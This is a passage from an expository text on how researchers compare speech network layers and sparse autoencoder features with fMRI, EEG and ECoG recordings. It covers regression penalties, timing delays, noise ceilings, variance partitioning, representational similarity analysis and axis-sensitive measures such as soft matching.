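$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\beta}}_{\text{Lasso}} = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}} \|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{X}\boldsymbol{\beta}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\boldsymbol{\beta}\|_1$$

Ridge penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it tends to produce many small weights rather than a few large ones. Lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. The standard SAE loss penalises feature strengths in the same way.

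The difference is clearest when two columns carry the same information. Suppose the best prediction needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The ridge penalty is $1^2 = 1$ if one column has all the weight, but only $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ if the weight is split equally, so ridge splits it equally. The Lasso penalty is 1 in both cases. If the columns differ slightly, Lasso will often keep one and drop the other, and a little noise can change which one it keeps. A Lasso model that keeps one vowel feature and drops a similar one is therefore weak evidence that the brain tracks the first and not the second.

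$\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. Researchers choose it by trying a range of values on parts of the training data, often separately for each voxel or electrode. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) cites earlier fMRI work in which different penalties gave similar results once tuned this way. The choice between ridge and Lasso therefore probably affects how the weights are interpreted more than it affects the score. Most of the studies discussed here use ridge. Rotating the predictors leaves the ridge penalty unchanged, so a feature basis and any rotation of it get the same score.

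### Matching the timing

The brain responds to sound with a delay, and fMRI adds a much longer one, called the haemodynamic delay, because it measures blood oxygen. *Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026) reports that the fMRI signal takes 3 to 4 seconds to peak after a burst of neural activity and another 4 to 6 seconds to return to its starting level. A scan taken as the listener hears "day" therefore mostly reflects words from several seconds earlier.

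The usual solution is to give the regression several delayed copies of the activations. In Dupré la Tour and colleagues' example, the delays are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, so the model predicts the scan at 30 seconds from the stimulus at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. Each copy has its own weights because blood flow responds faster in some places than in others. The extra copies make the regression larger, since five copies of a 768-number activation require 3,840 weights for every voxel.

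EEG and ECoG need much finer steps. The standard model for these recordings is the temporal response function (TRF), which describes how the response to a brief change in the sound unfolds over the following fraction of a second. Crosse, Di Liberto and colleagues (2016), in *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox*, write it as a convolution:

$$r(t,n) = \sum_{\tau} w(\tau,n)\, s(t-\tau) + \varepsilon(t,n)$$

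Here $r(t,n)$ is the recorded response at time $t$ on channel $n$, $s(t-\tau)$ is the value of a stimulus property $\tau$ earlier, and $\varepsilon(t,n)$ is the part of the response the model doesn't predict. The weights $w(\tau,n)$ are the TRF. If $s$ is the loudness of the speech, the weight at 100 milliseconds is how much the voltage changes 100 milliseconds after the loudness rises by one unit. The model adds up these effects over all the lags. For an activation with many numbers, each number has its own TRF, and the model adds up the effects of all the numbers.

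The delayed copies used for fMRI follow the same formula, with lags of seconds instead of milliseconds. Researchers can fit both versions with ridge regression by giving each lag its own column in $\mathbf{X}$. Loudness changes gradually in speech, so its value now is close to its value 50 milliseconds ago. Correlating the sound with the recording at each lag separately would therefore smear one brief response over many lags. Fitting all the lags together largely corrects for this.

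*Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* (Crosse, Zuk and colleagues, 2021) suggests lags such as 0 to 300 milliseconds for the cortex. Including all those lags in one model is easy with one loudness value per time point but much harder with a whole activation. Vaidya and colleagues estimated that ECoG could require 20 or more lags at 20 samples a second, or more than 15,000 columns for a 768-number activation. They instead fitted a separate model at each of 81 lags between −2 and +2 seconds and reported the best one. The highest of 81 scores will tend to be somewhat too high, because choosing the highest favors lags where noise happened to raise the score. This is less of a problem when the aim is to compare two networks scored in the same way, as in their study.

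### The noise ceiling

Two recordings of the same person hearing the same sentence will differ, because attention drifts, the heart and lungs move the brain slightly, and the equipment adds noise. An encoding model makes the same prediction both times, so it cannot account for these differences, and even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation a perfect model could reach.

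Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, divide the variance of the recorded responses into a part that comes from real differences between stimuli and a part that comes from measurement noise. The highest correlation that a model can be expected to reach is then

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}}$$

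To estimate the ceiling, researchers play each stimulus several times. One method is to average the recordings from each half of the repetitions and correlate the two averages. If that correlation is $r_h$, the ceiling for the average of all the repetitions is $\sqrt{2r_h/(1+r_h)}$.

In an invented example, one HuBERT layer predicts the activity of a voxel with a correlation of 0.30, and the voxel's noise ceiling is 0.50. The layer reaches

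$$\frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.60$$

of the achievable correlation. Researchers often want the share of variance instead, which requires squaring both numbers:

$$\frac{0.30^2}{0.50^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.25} = 0.36$$

So only 25% of the variance in the recording is repeatable, and the layer accounts for 9 of those 25 percentage points. Two papers could correctly report this same result as "60% of the ceiling" and "36% of the explainable variance". Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, $R^2$, only if the predictions are also on the right scale. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues note that correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, while $R^2$ depends on it and can be negative on new data.

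A linear combination of the layer's outputs predicts just over a third of the voxel's repeatable response, but this result does not show which of the layer's features were responsible or whether a plain spectrogram would have done as well. The missing 64% is not necessarily something HuBERT fails to represent. The ceiling assumes unlimited training data and no penalty on the weights, so a regression fitted to a few hours of scans could fall short of it even with the right features.

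Dividing by the ceiling also makes scores from noisy voxels unreliable. A voxel with a correlation of 0.09 and a ceiling of 0.10 has a normalised score of 0.90, but a small error in either number would change that score substantially. The ceiling depends on how many scans are averaged. Vaidya and colleagues tested their fMRI models on a story that each participant had heard ten times. The average of ten scans is less noisy than a single scan, so a raw correlation from this test is not comparable with one from a story heard once.

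### Separating acoustic and network contributions

A high score for a HuBERT layer could simply mean that the layer still contains the spectrogram and that the voxel responds to sound frequencies. Variance partitioning tests this by fitting three models, one with the acoustic description $A$, one with the network's activations $N$, and one with both. Shimizu and colleagues define the shares as

$$R^2_{\text{unique}(N)} = R^2_{A,N} - R^2_{A}, \qquad R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_{A} + R^2_{N} - R^2_{A,N}$$

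The acoustic description's unique share is likewise $R^2_{A,N} - R^2_{N}$. In a second invented example, the acoustic model has an $R^2$ of 0.10, the network model 0.14 and the joint model 0.15.

| Share | Calculation | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only: 0.05 | 0.15 − 0.10 | The layer predicts activity that this acoustic description misses | That the extra information is phonetic or semantic, because it could be a property of the sound that the description left out |
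| Acoustic only: 0.01 | 0.15 − 0.14 | The description may contain a little that the layer has lost | That the loss is real, because a difference this small could be noise |
| Common: 0.09 | 0.10 + 0.14 − 0.15 | Either set can predict this part of the activity | Which of the two sets, if either, the brain represents |

The shares add up to the joint score of 0.15. The acoustics also explain about 64% of what the network explains (0.09 of 0.14). Sounds and words are correlated in ordinary speech, so a region that responded only to words could still produce a large common share. The 64% therefore doesn't mean that the voxel is 64% acoustic.

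The joint model needs some care because the two sets can differ greatly in size. One penalty for all the weights would probably be too strong for one set or too weak for the other. Banded ridge regression gives each set its own:

$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\beta}} = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}} \|\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{X}_A\boldsymbol{\beta}_A - \mathbf{X}_N\boldsymbol{\beta}_N\|_2^2 + \alpha_A\|\boldsymbol{\beta}_A\|_2^2 + \alpha_N\|\boldsymbol{\beta}_N\|_2^2$$

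Dupré la Tour and colleagues show how much a joint model can change the interpretation, using fMRI recordings of people watching silent film clips. On its own, a description of the objects and actions in the clips predicted responses even in early visual areas, which process simple properties such as edges and motion. When they added a description of the motion and fitted both with banded ridge, the description of objects and actions predicted responses only in areas that specialise in such categories. The earlier result arose because certain objects tend to move in certain ways.

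Shimizu and colleagues applied the same method to speech, with six sets of simple features that ranged from spectrograms to answers to questions about what each word meant. Together, these sets accounted for more than 95% of the variance that the networks explained in the earliest layers of Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, and more than 75% in the last layers. The sets also included phonemes, grammar and meaning, so the result does not show that the match is only acoustic. It suggests that researchers can explain most of the match without features that only a network could have discovered.

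### Assigning a layer to a brain region

To compare the order of a network's layers with the cortical hierarchy, researchers usually fit one encoding model per layer and label each voxel or electrode with the layer that predicts it best. If early layers best predict Heschl's gyrus and later ones best predict the superior temporal gyrus, they take this as support for a shared order.

*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* used fMRI recordings from two earlier experiments, in which a total of 28 people heard 165 two-second natural sounds. The researchers fitted their encoding models on 83 sounds and tested them on the other 82, repeating this for ten random divisions. To measure how well a network predicted each voxel, they chose its best layer using separate data. Choosing it on the test data would have favored layers that happened to match the noise in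 that data.

Separate data do not solve the problem of a flat curve. Suppose, in another invented case, that layers 6 to 9 predict a voxel with correlations of 0.301, 0.304, 0.306 and 0.305. The voxel is labelled "layer 8", but another half hour of speech could easily have changed the label to layer 7 or 9. Flat curves are to be expected in speech networks, because each layer of Whisper or HuBERT adds a change to its input and passes on the sum, so neighbouring layers have a lot in common. The map shows which layer predicts the voxel best, but not by how much.

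In *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding*, Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues (2026) tested such differences on the Podcast dataset with Whisper-base, a smaller version of Whisper. They replaced the linear regression with a small recurrent network and averaged the scores within each patient before comparing layers. Layer 4 was reliably better than layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, but not layer 5 (corrected p-value of 0.22, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The team also mapped the best layer for every electrode, but the choice between layers 4 and 5 at a single electrode means very little if the combined data from nine patients show no reliable difference between them.

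The method can also yield a best layer for a brain region whose activity may have no counterpart in the network. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) used two text-only language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia, to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Layer 6 of GPT-2 and layer 5 of Pythia best predicted the brain's language network, but the same layers also best predicted the primary visual cortex, although the participants were listening and not watching. A best-layer map is therefore hard to interpret without the prediction scores. A stronger test would show the scores at every layer for each region and check that the difference between early and late layers holds across listeners.

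### Choices that change the score

Two teams can use the same network and recordings and report quite different scores. Binhuraib and colleagues built a software library to compare the choices behind such differences and tried it on three fMRI datasets of people listening to stories. They used GPT-2 small for most comparisons, so effect sizes may differ for speech networks.

Delays are one such choice. Binhuraib and colleagues reviewed four well-known studies, of which one used no delayed copies and the others used four, six and eight. When Binhuraib and colleagues ran their own tests, scores improved as they added delays up to about 9 to 12 seconds in two of the collections and up to a somewhat shorter delay in the third, then levelled off or fell. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses only delays of 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4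 seconds. A model with too few delays could score badly because of its timing even if its features were right.

Researchers also have to decide how to pool the many activations that fall within one scan or time window. Binhuraib and colleagues found that averaging and adding worked about equally well, while keeping only the last activation in each scan was consistently worse. But averaging can still make predictions much less accurate when the recording is fast. Ciferri and colleagues compared two linear models of ECoG, one that averaged Whisper's activations around each word and one that kept them in order. In the right lateral belt, next to the primary auditory cortex, keeping the order raised the mean correlation from 0.10 to 0.17, and their recurrent model reached 0.22. These averages come from only five electrodes. All three models used the same layer of Whisper, so the gain came from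 how they handled time.

Voxel selection can matter as much as either of these. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* includes voxels in the temporal lobe that responded more to sound than to silence and gave similar responses when the sounds were repeated. Neither criterion depends on how well a network predicts the voxel. *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* (2026) also looks at the 10,000 voxels with the highest correlations in each participant. This is a reasonable way to find where a model works best, but averaging over those voxels would overestimate how well it works, because some of them are included by chance.

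The last choice is how to divide the recording into training and test data. Shimizu and colleagues and Ciferri and colleagues kept continuous stretches of the recording together, because shuffling individual moments between the two sets inflates the score. Binhuraib and colleagues also tried removing the moments on either side of each boundary, which lowered the scores a little further.

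## Representational similarity analysis, and why a match does not single out one set of features

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares only how far apart two systems place the same pairs of stimuli, so it fits no weights, whereas an encoding model fits hundreds before it produces a score. Researchers can therefore apply RSA to systems with very different outputs, such as a HuBERT layer with 768 numbers and an EEG cap with 64 sensors. But premise 3 requires a score that would change if someone described the network with a different set of features, and the distances between stimuli mostly stay the same when the description changes.

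### From stimuli to a score

The consonants /b/, /p/, /d/ and /t/ differ in voicing and place of articulation. /b/ and /d/ are voiced, meaning the vocal folds vibrate, while /p/ and /t/ are not. Speakers make /b/ and /p/ with the lips and /d/ and /t/ with the tongue. In an invented example, a network layer outputs one number for voicing and one for place, which puts /b/ at (1, 1), /p/ at (−1, 1), /d/ at (1, −1) and /t/ at (−1, −1). The example also has two recording sites in the brain, one that responds only to voicing and one that responds only to place.

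1. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems and records a pattern of activity for each stimulus.
2. Within each system, they calculate the distance between every pair of patterns, here the ordinary Euclidean distance.
3. They put the distances in a square table with a row and a column for each stimulus, called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The two halves of the table are mirror images, so $n$ stimuli give $n(n-1)/2$ separate distances.
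4. They correlate the distances from one system with those from the other. The correlation is the RSA score.

| Pair | Network layer | Voicing site | Place site |
|---|---|---|---|
| /b/ and /p/ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| /b/ and /d/ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| /b/ and /t/ | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |
| /p/ and /d/ | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |
| /p/ and /t/ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| /d/ and /t/ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The layer has an RSA score of 0.5 with the voicing site and 0.5 with the place site, so we cannot tell from the score alone which property the layer shares with a site. An encoding model would predict either site perfectly, because it can give the irrelevant number a weight of zero.

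Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related to RSA. It replaces the distances with the similarity of each pair of patterns, usually their inner product after subtracting the average pattern, and then compares the two tables. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that RSA based on inner products and linear CKA approach the same value for large samples, provided the underlying features are uncorrelated and equally variable. Most of what follows applies to both methods.

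### An EEG study of speech in noise

*Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used RSA to compare listeners with AV-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT that processes video as well as sound. Twenty native English speakers heard 16 speech clips of about a minute each, mixed with roadside or playground noise, while they watched a video of a noisy scene. The team kept 48 seconds of each clip and built a 16-by-16 RDM for every network layer and for every listener and EEG channel, so each comparison used 120 distances.

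When the video matched the noise, every layer had a significant RSA score with the EEG at most channels. The scores rose from layer 1 to layer 11 and fell at layer 12. To separate acoustic from linguistic processing, the team used temporal response functions (TRFs) to simulate each listener's response to four properties of the clips: the loudness of the speech, the loudness of the noise, the start of each word, and how unexpected each word was. In the original network, layers 1 to 7 matched the simulated acoustic responses better, while layers 9 to 11 matched the linguistic ones better. After the team trained the network further to recognise speech in noise, the switch came earlier, between layers 5 and 6.

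The brain contributes little to the second result, so these results are weaker evidence for a shared order from sound to language than they appear. A simulated response to unexpected words is the list of their surprise values, smoothed by the listener's TRF. Two clips are far apart in that RDM mainly because their surprising words came at different moments. The result therefore mostly reflects how AV-HuBERT's layers relate to properties of the clips.

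The match also depended on the video. When the video did not fit the noise, the RSA score remained significant only in the first layer of the original network and in no layer of the further-trained one. Luo and colleagues link this contrast to the further training, which used only scenes where the video fit the noise, but the match also mostly disappeared in the original network, which had no such training.

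### High scores between unlike systems

RSA can also give a high score to systems with very little in common. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one network to classify ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained a second on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. They placed the pixels so that the distances between them followed the first network's distances between categories. The second network learned to use only the pixel, and performed near chance without it. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained ones. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the first network's distances.

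Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region that supports object recognition. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary images did. They call this the mimic effect.

In both experiments, the team had copied the positions from the system they wanted to match, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Their last experiment placed the pixels according to the hierarchy of the categories, without using brain data. Animate things went at one end of the image and inanimate things at the other, then humans were separated from animals, and faces from bodies. The resulting network matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. With random positions, the score was significantly lower.

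This experiment matters most for claims about feature hierarchies, because speech sounds also fall into nested groups, like the branches of a tree. Vowels as a group differ from consonants in loudness and duration as well as in identity. A network that tracked only loudness could therefore produce some of the same tree-like distances as a brain region that identifies phonemes. A tree-like RDM in both systems is weak evidence that they use the same features, let alone the same hierarchy of features.

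One reply, which philosophers call holism, is that the pattern of distances is the representation, so two systems with matching distances represent the stimuli in the same way, whatever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the match can change with the stimuli (the "modulation effect"), so even a holist has to say which stimuli the claim covers. Holism is also little help in validating features, because under holism the choice of features is irrelevant.

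Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen defend RSA on more practical grounds, arguing that a brain area that reads another area's output may depend on the distances between patterns and not on which neuron carries which information. Dujmović and colleagues accept this, but object that RSA also discards information about which stimulus properties produced the distances. They do not reject the method, and they acknowledge that showing a published match to be spurious would require finding the confound behind it. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024) recommend studies that manipulate the images for theoretical reasons. In speech, that could mean equalising the loudness and duration of the phonemes before comparing the network with the brain.

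### Rotating the features

Better stimuli can reduce confounds, but a second problem would remain even with perfect stimuli and noiseless recordings. It appears when the four consonants are rotated by 45 degrees around the origin.

| Consonant | Voicing and place axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| /b/ | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| /p/ | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| /d/ | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| /t/ | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

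The first new axis separates /d/ from /p/ and is zero for the other two consonants. The second separates /b/ from /t/. Neither corresponds to a category that phoneticians use. Yet every distance is the same as before: /b/ and /p/, for example, are still $\sqrt{1.41^2+1.41^2}=2$ apart. The same holds in any number of dimensions. For a rotation matrix $\mathbf{Q}$,

$$\|\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{x}_j\|_2 = \|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\|_2$$

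so an RSA score based on Euclidean distances cannot change. One researcher could report that the layer has a voicing feature and a place feature, another that it has a "/d/ or /p/" feature and a "/b/ or /t/" feature, and RSA would support both equally.

Encoding models with a ridge penalty have the same limitation. Predicting the voicing site takes one weight of 1 on the original axes and two weights of 0.707 on the rotated ones. The ridge penalty is $1^2=1$ in the first case and $0.707^2+0.707^2=1$ in the second, so the two models make identical predictions. The Lasso penalty, by contrast, rises from 1 to 1.41. A high ridge score shows that a weighted sum can extract voicing from the layer, but not that voicing is one of the layer's features.

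### Why a sparse autoencoder can match the dense score

An SAE is more than a rotation, since it turns 768 numbers into thousands of feature strengths, most of them zero. It still allows a similar substitution. Suppose a regression predicts a voxel by taking a weighted sum of the reconstructed activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $c$. Since $\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$,

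$$\mathbf{w}^\top\hat{\mathbf{x}}+c = (\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^\top\mathbf{w})^\top\mathbf{z} + (\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}+c)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the feature strengths $\mathbf{z}$ plus a constant, so any linear prediction from the reconstruction is also a linear prediction from the features. Applying the same weights to the original activation changes the prediction by $\mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$, which is small if the SAE reconstructs the activation well along $\mathbf{w}$, the direction used to predict the voxel.

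This derivation doesn't require individual features to be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as fully trained ones, so a regression on the partly random SAEs' features could come nearly as close to the dense score (the score of the original activations) as a regression on the trained SAEs' features. If a paper reports that SAE features predict brain responses about as well as HuBERT's activations do, the result mostly confirms that the SAE preserved the information in those activations.

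The derivation shows that suitable weights exist, but a regression may not find them. With 6,144 features, it would need almost as many weights as the Podcast recordings have time points (7,200), even before adding delayed copies. The ridge penalty also differs between $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^\top\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}$. And a reconstruction that explains 85% of the variance could omit the direction a voxel depends on. A dictionary could score below the dense activations for any of these reasons, so a lower score is not good evidence against its features either.

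### Where the invariance stops

Rotation can change the results of some versions of RSA. Many researchers use correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across units. This calculation subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and that average depends on the axes. In the consonant example, which is an extreme case, /b/ has the same value on both original axes, so its pattern has no variance and the correlation is undefined until the axes are rotated. The effect is usually much smaller with hundreds of units, because the average is only one direction among hundreds, but it can matter if all the units rise and fall together.

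RSA on the sparse code is also different from RSA on the activations. Ignoring the reconstruction error, the squared distance between two activations is

$$\|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\|_2^2 = (\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_j)^\top\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^\top\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_j)$$

while the squared distance between the two sparse codes leaves out the matrix in the middle. That matrix records how much the feature directions overlap. If "ay" and "ee" have overlapping directions, an "ay" and an "ee" of equal strength are closer in the activations than in the sparse code, where each feature has an axis of its own. The RSA score can therefore depend on the dictionary. It still does not depend on the individual features, because rotating the sparse code would leave its distances unchanged too.

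Liu and colleagues calculated how much this overlap can lower a score. If two systems contain the same $n$ features but each packs them randomly and independently into a smaller number of neurons, $m$, the expected RSA score is roughly $m/(m+n)$. With 6,144 features and 768 neurons, that is about 0.11. In simulations, pairs that shared only some of their features sometimes scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs that shared all of them were more compressed. The formula also assumes that features are uncorrelated. Two speech networks, or a network and a brain, could easily pack features in similar ways, so 0.11 is closer to a worst case than to a prediction. Even so, a low score is a poor reason to conclude that two systems have different features.

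A high score can come from a small part of each system. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that two systems may align closely even if they share only some features. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reducing each vision network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the human brain. If speech networks are similar, the match between HuBERT and the cortex provides almost no evidence about most of the 6,144 features in a dictionary.

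### Measures that depend on the axes

Premise 3 needs a measure that penalises the wrong axes. Lasso is one option because it penalises two mixed weights more than a single voicing weight. In the consonant example, a Lasso penalty with $\lambda=2$ shrinks the predicted voicing response to 75% of its true size on the original axes and 65% on the rotated ones. The correlation is 1 in both cases, so the usual score would not show this difference. But with hundreds of noisy features, spreading one property over many small weights is likely to reduce accuracy too.

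A more direct method pairs each unit in one system with a unit in the other and averages the correlations between partners. On the original axes, the voicing site pairs with the voicing axis and the place site with the place axis, each with a correlation of 1. After the rotation, neither site has a correlation stronger than 0.71 with any axis.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extend one-to-one matching to systems of different sizes. Each of the $N_x$ units in the first system has a total weight of $1/N_x$ to divide among partners, and each of the $N_y$ units in the second receives a total of $1/N_y$. The score is the best weighted average correlation under these rules:

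$$s(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{Y}) = \max_{\mathbf{P}}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{y}_j)$$

A simpler alternative, semi-matching, pairs each unit in one system with its best match in the other, even if several units share the same match. Khosla and Williams point out that this favours large systems. In their example, two small networks have no similarity to each other, yet each matches a third network perfectly because the third contains copies of both. Under soft matching, each scores 0.5 against the third network. An SAE dictionary is a large system, so semi-matching will tend to make it look more brain-like than the 768 numbers it came from.

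Khosla and Williams used soft matching to test whether networks have privileged axes, meaning axes that recur across systems more than random ones would. They rotated one network's activations in small steps from the original axes to random ones, recalculating the score each time. The match between image networks declined steadily, even when the networks had different architectures or training data. They also compared four image networks with fMRI recordings. Linear regression gave the networks and brain regions similar scores, while soft matching distinguished them and gave higher scores to the visual stream that neuroscientists associate with object recognition.

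*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava et al., 2025) examines whether the tuning of individual neurons matters in brains as well as networks. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia et al., 2026) reports that related work by Khosla's team found privileged axes in vision and hearing networks and in the sensory cortex. De Varda and colleagues tested 12 language models against fMRI recordings of people reading sentences. They paired each voxel with the single best model axis on one set of passages and measured the correlation on another.

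| Comparison | Original axes | Random axes |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Language models and the brain, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Language models and the brain, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

All 12 models matched the brain better on their original axes in both experiments, but the effect was small, since random axes kept 83% and 73% of the two brain scores. Most of a single-axis match therefore remains when the axes are rotated at random, and only the drop under rotation is evidence about whether the original axes are the right ones. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that best matched the brain and found that the original axes scored well below it. They call the axes partially canonical.

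A network's own axes plausibly have some special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a privileged basis as one that encourages features to line up with neurons, and adds that they often do not. Khosla and Williams suggest that this pressure comes from nonlinear operations, which networks apply to one neuron at a time. Without them, the next layer could fully undo any rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) casts doubt on how far trained networks have such a basis.

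*Contravariance Theory* (2026) challenges the argument from rotation more directly. It holds that a hard task can force privileged axes to emerge, so two minimal solutions whose spaces match up to a linear transformation should also have matching axes. If this is right, RSA and ridge scores could provide indirect evidence about axes, but only if HuBERT and the auditory cortex were both shown to be minimal solutions to the same task. Those axes would also be the network's own neurons, so the scores would not be evidence for an SAE dictionary.

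### Whether SAE features improve the match

SAE features sometimes predict the brain better than the original activations do, which the argument about reconstruction does not explain. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) proposes that superposition hides shared features and that SAEs recover them. For example, a neuron that mixes three features equally has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{3}\approx0.58$ with a neuron in another network that represents only one of them, even if both networks represent all three.

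They first trained pairs of small networks to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair had different random starting points and packed the features differently. Replacing the neurons with SAE features raised the soft matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, possibly because the smallest pair shared few features. In image networks, the replacement raised the score in the deeper layers but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

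Longon and colleagues used ridge regression to predict fMRI responses in the high-level visual cortex of four people looking at photographs. In one participant, SAE features raised the score by 13.9% for ResNet50 and by 3.5% for a vision transformer, and the other three showed similar patterns. SAE features can improve a regression because the SAE's encoder is nonlinear. When thousands of features share a few hundred neurons, weighted sums of the neurons can't separate them all, but an encoder that sets most feature strengths to zero may be able to.

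The gain is evidence that the SAE made useful information easier to read out, but Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may have built new features rather than found the network's own. They used SAEs with random weights to check that size and sparsity alone did not explain their results. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, which still learn to reconstruct activations, would be a stricter control, as would a second trained SAE. Only about half of the SAE features from HuBERT's layer 12 reappeared when Aparin and colleagues changed the random seed. If two SAEs trained with different seeds improved the prediction of brain responses equally, the improvement could not validate the features that only one of them contains.

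### Matching single SAE features to voxels

In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) matched individual SAE features to individual voxels without using regression. They trained SAEs on every layer of six vision models, with 16 times as many features as the layer had outputs, and used fMRI recordings of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. For each voxel, they picked the feature whose responses to the photographs were most similar to the voxel's, measured by the cosine between their standardised responses, which is the same as their correlation.

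The best match for any voxel had a similarity of 0.76, but the average over voxels was between 0.20 and 0.29 for the eight participants, even when matches could come from any of the six models. The matched features were often easy to interpret. Those most similar to voxels in a face-selective region responded to faces, and those matched to regions selective for bodies, scenes, words or food responded to those categories. Early layers tended to match early visual areas.

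Choosing the best of so many candidates inflates the similarity, but not enough to explain these averages. A 12-layer model with 768 outputs per layer gives about 147,000 features to choose from. If all of them were unrelated to a voxel and independent of one another, the best would still reach a similarity of about 0.05 over 9,000 photographs.

More seriously, the study does not compare SAE features with other directions. Mao and colleagues calculated the similarities before applying the function that sets negative strengths to zero, so each feature was just a weighted sum of the layer's outputs. The matching therefore did not use the sparsity that is supposed to distinguish SAE features from other directions. Any large collection of directions in the same space would include some close to the one that matches a face-selective voxel, and those would respond to faces too. The team also used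 only one SAE design and one set of training choices, and note that other choices might change the results.

A fairer test would match each voxel to the best of the same number of random directions, with the same overall variance as the SAE's, and score both sets on new photographs. De Varda and colleagues' results suggest that the random directions would do quite well. The difference between the two scores would be the part of the match that depends on the SAE features. The same comparison would work for HuBERT and ECoG, with electrodes instead of voxels and new sentences instead of photographs.

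## Do speech network layers follow the order of the auditory cortex?

The order of a network's layers is easier to compare with the brain than its individual features are. Rotating the activations of HuBERT's tenth layer changes its features but not its ridge or RSA score, so these scores can't identify the layer's features. They can still show that layer 10 matches one cortical region better than layer 1 does, and that the reverse is true for another region. Such a match supports a claim about layer order only if neuroscientists know the order of the cortical regions from evidence other than the networks (premise 2).

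### From one network to nineteen

Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), whose approach later studies followed, trained a network to recognise words and musical genres. It performed about as well as people and made similar errors. They used its layers to predict the fMRI responses of eight people to natural sounds. The network predicted responses in the auditory cortex substantially better than a standard model built from fixed filters, each tuned to a particular pattern of frequency and time. Middle layers best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted those in the regions around it.

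Because a network's layers form a strict sequence, Kell and colleagues took their match with the auditory cortex as a sign that the cortex is hierarchical too. *A hierarchy of processing complexity and timescales for natural sounds* (2025) takes a similar approach, using the layers of a sound-categorising network to model recordings from 20 patients. Interpretability researchers want to argue in the opposite direction, from the cortex to the network, but the same data can't support both arguments. If we believe in the cortical order because the cortex matches a network, that order can't independently confirm the network's.

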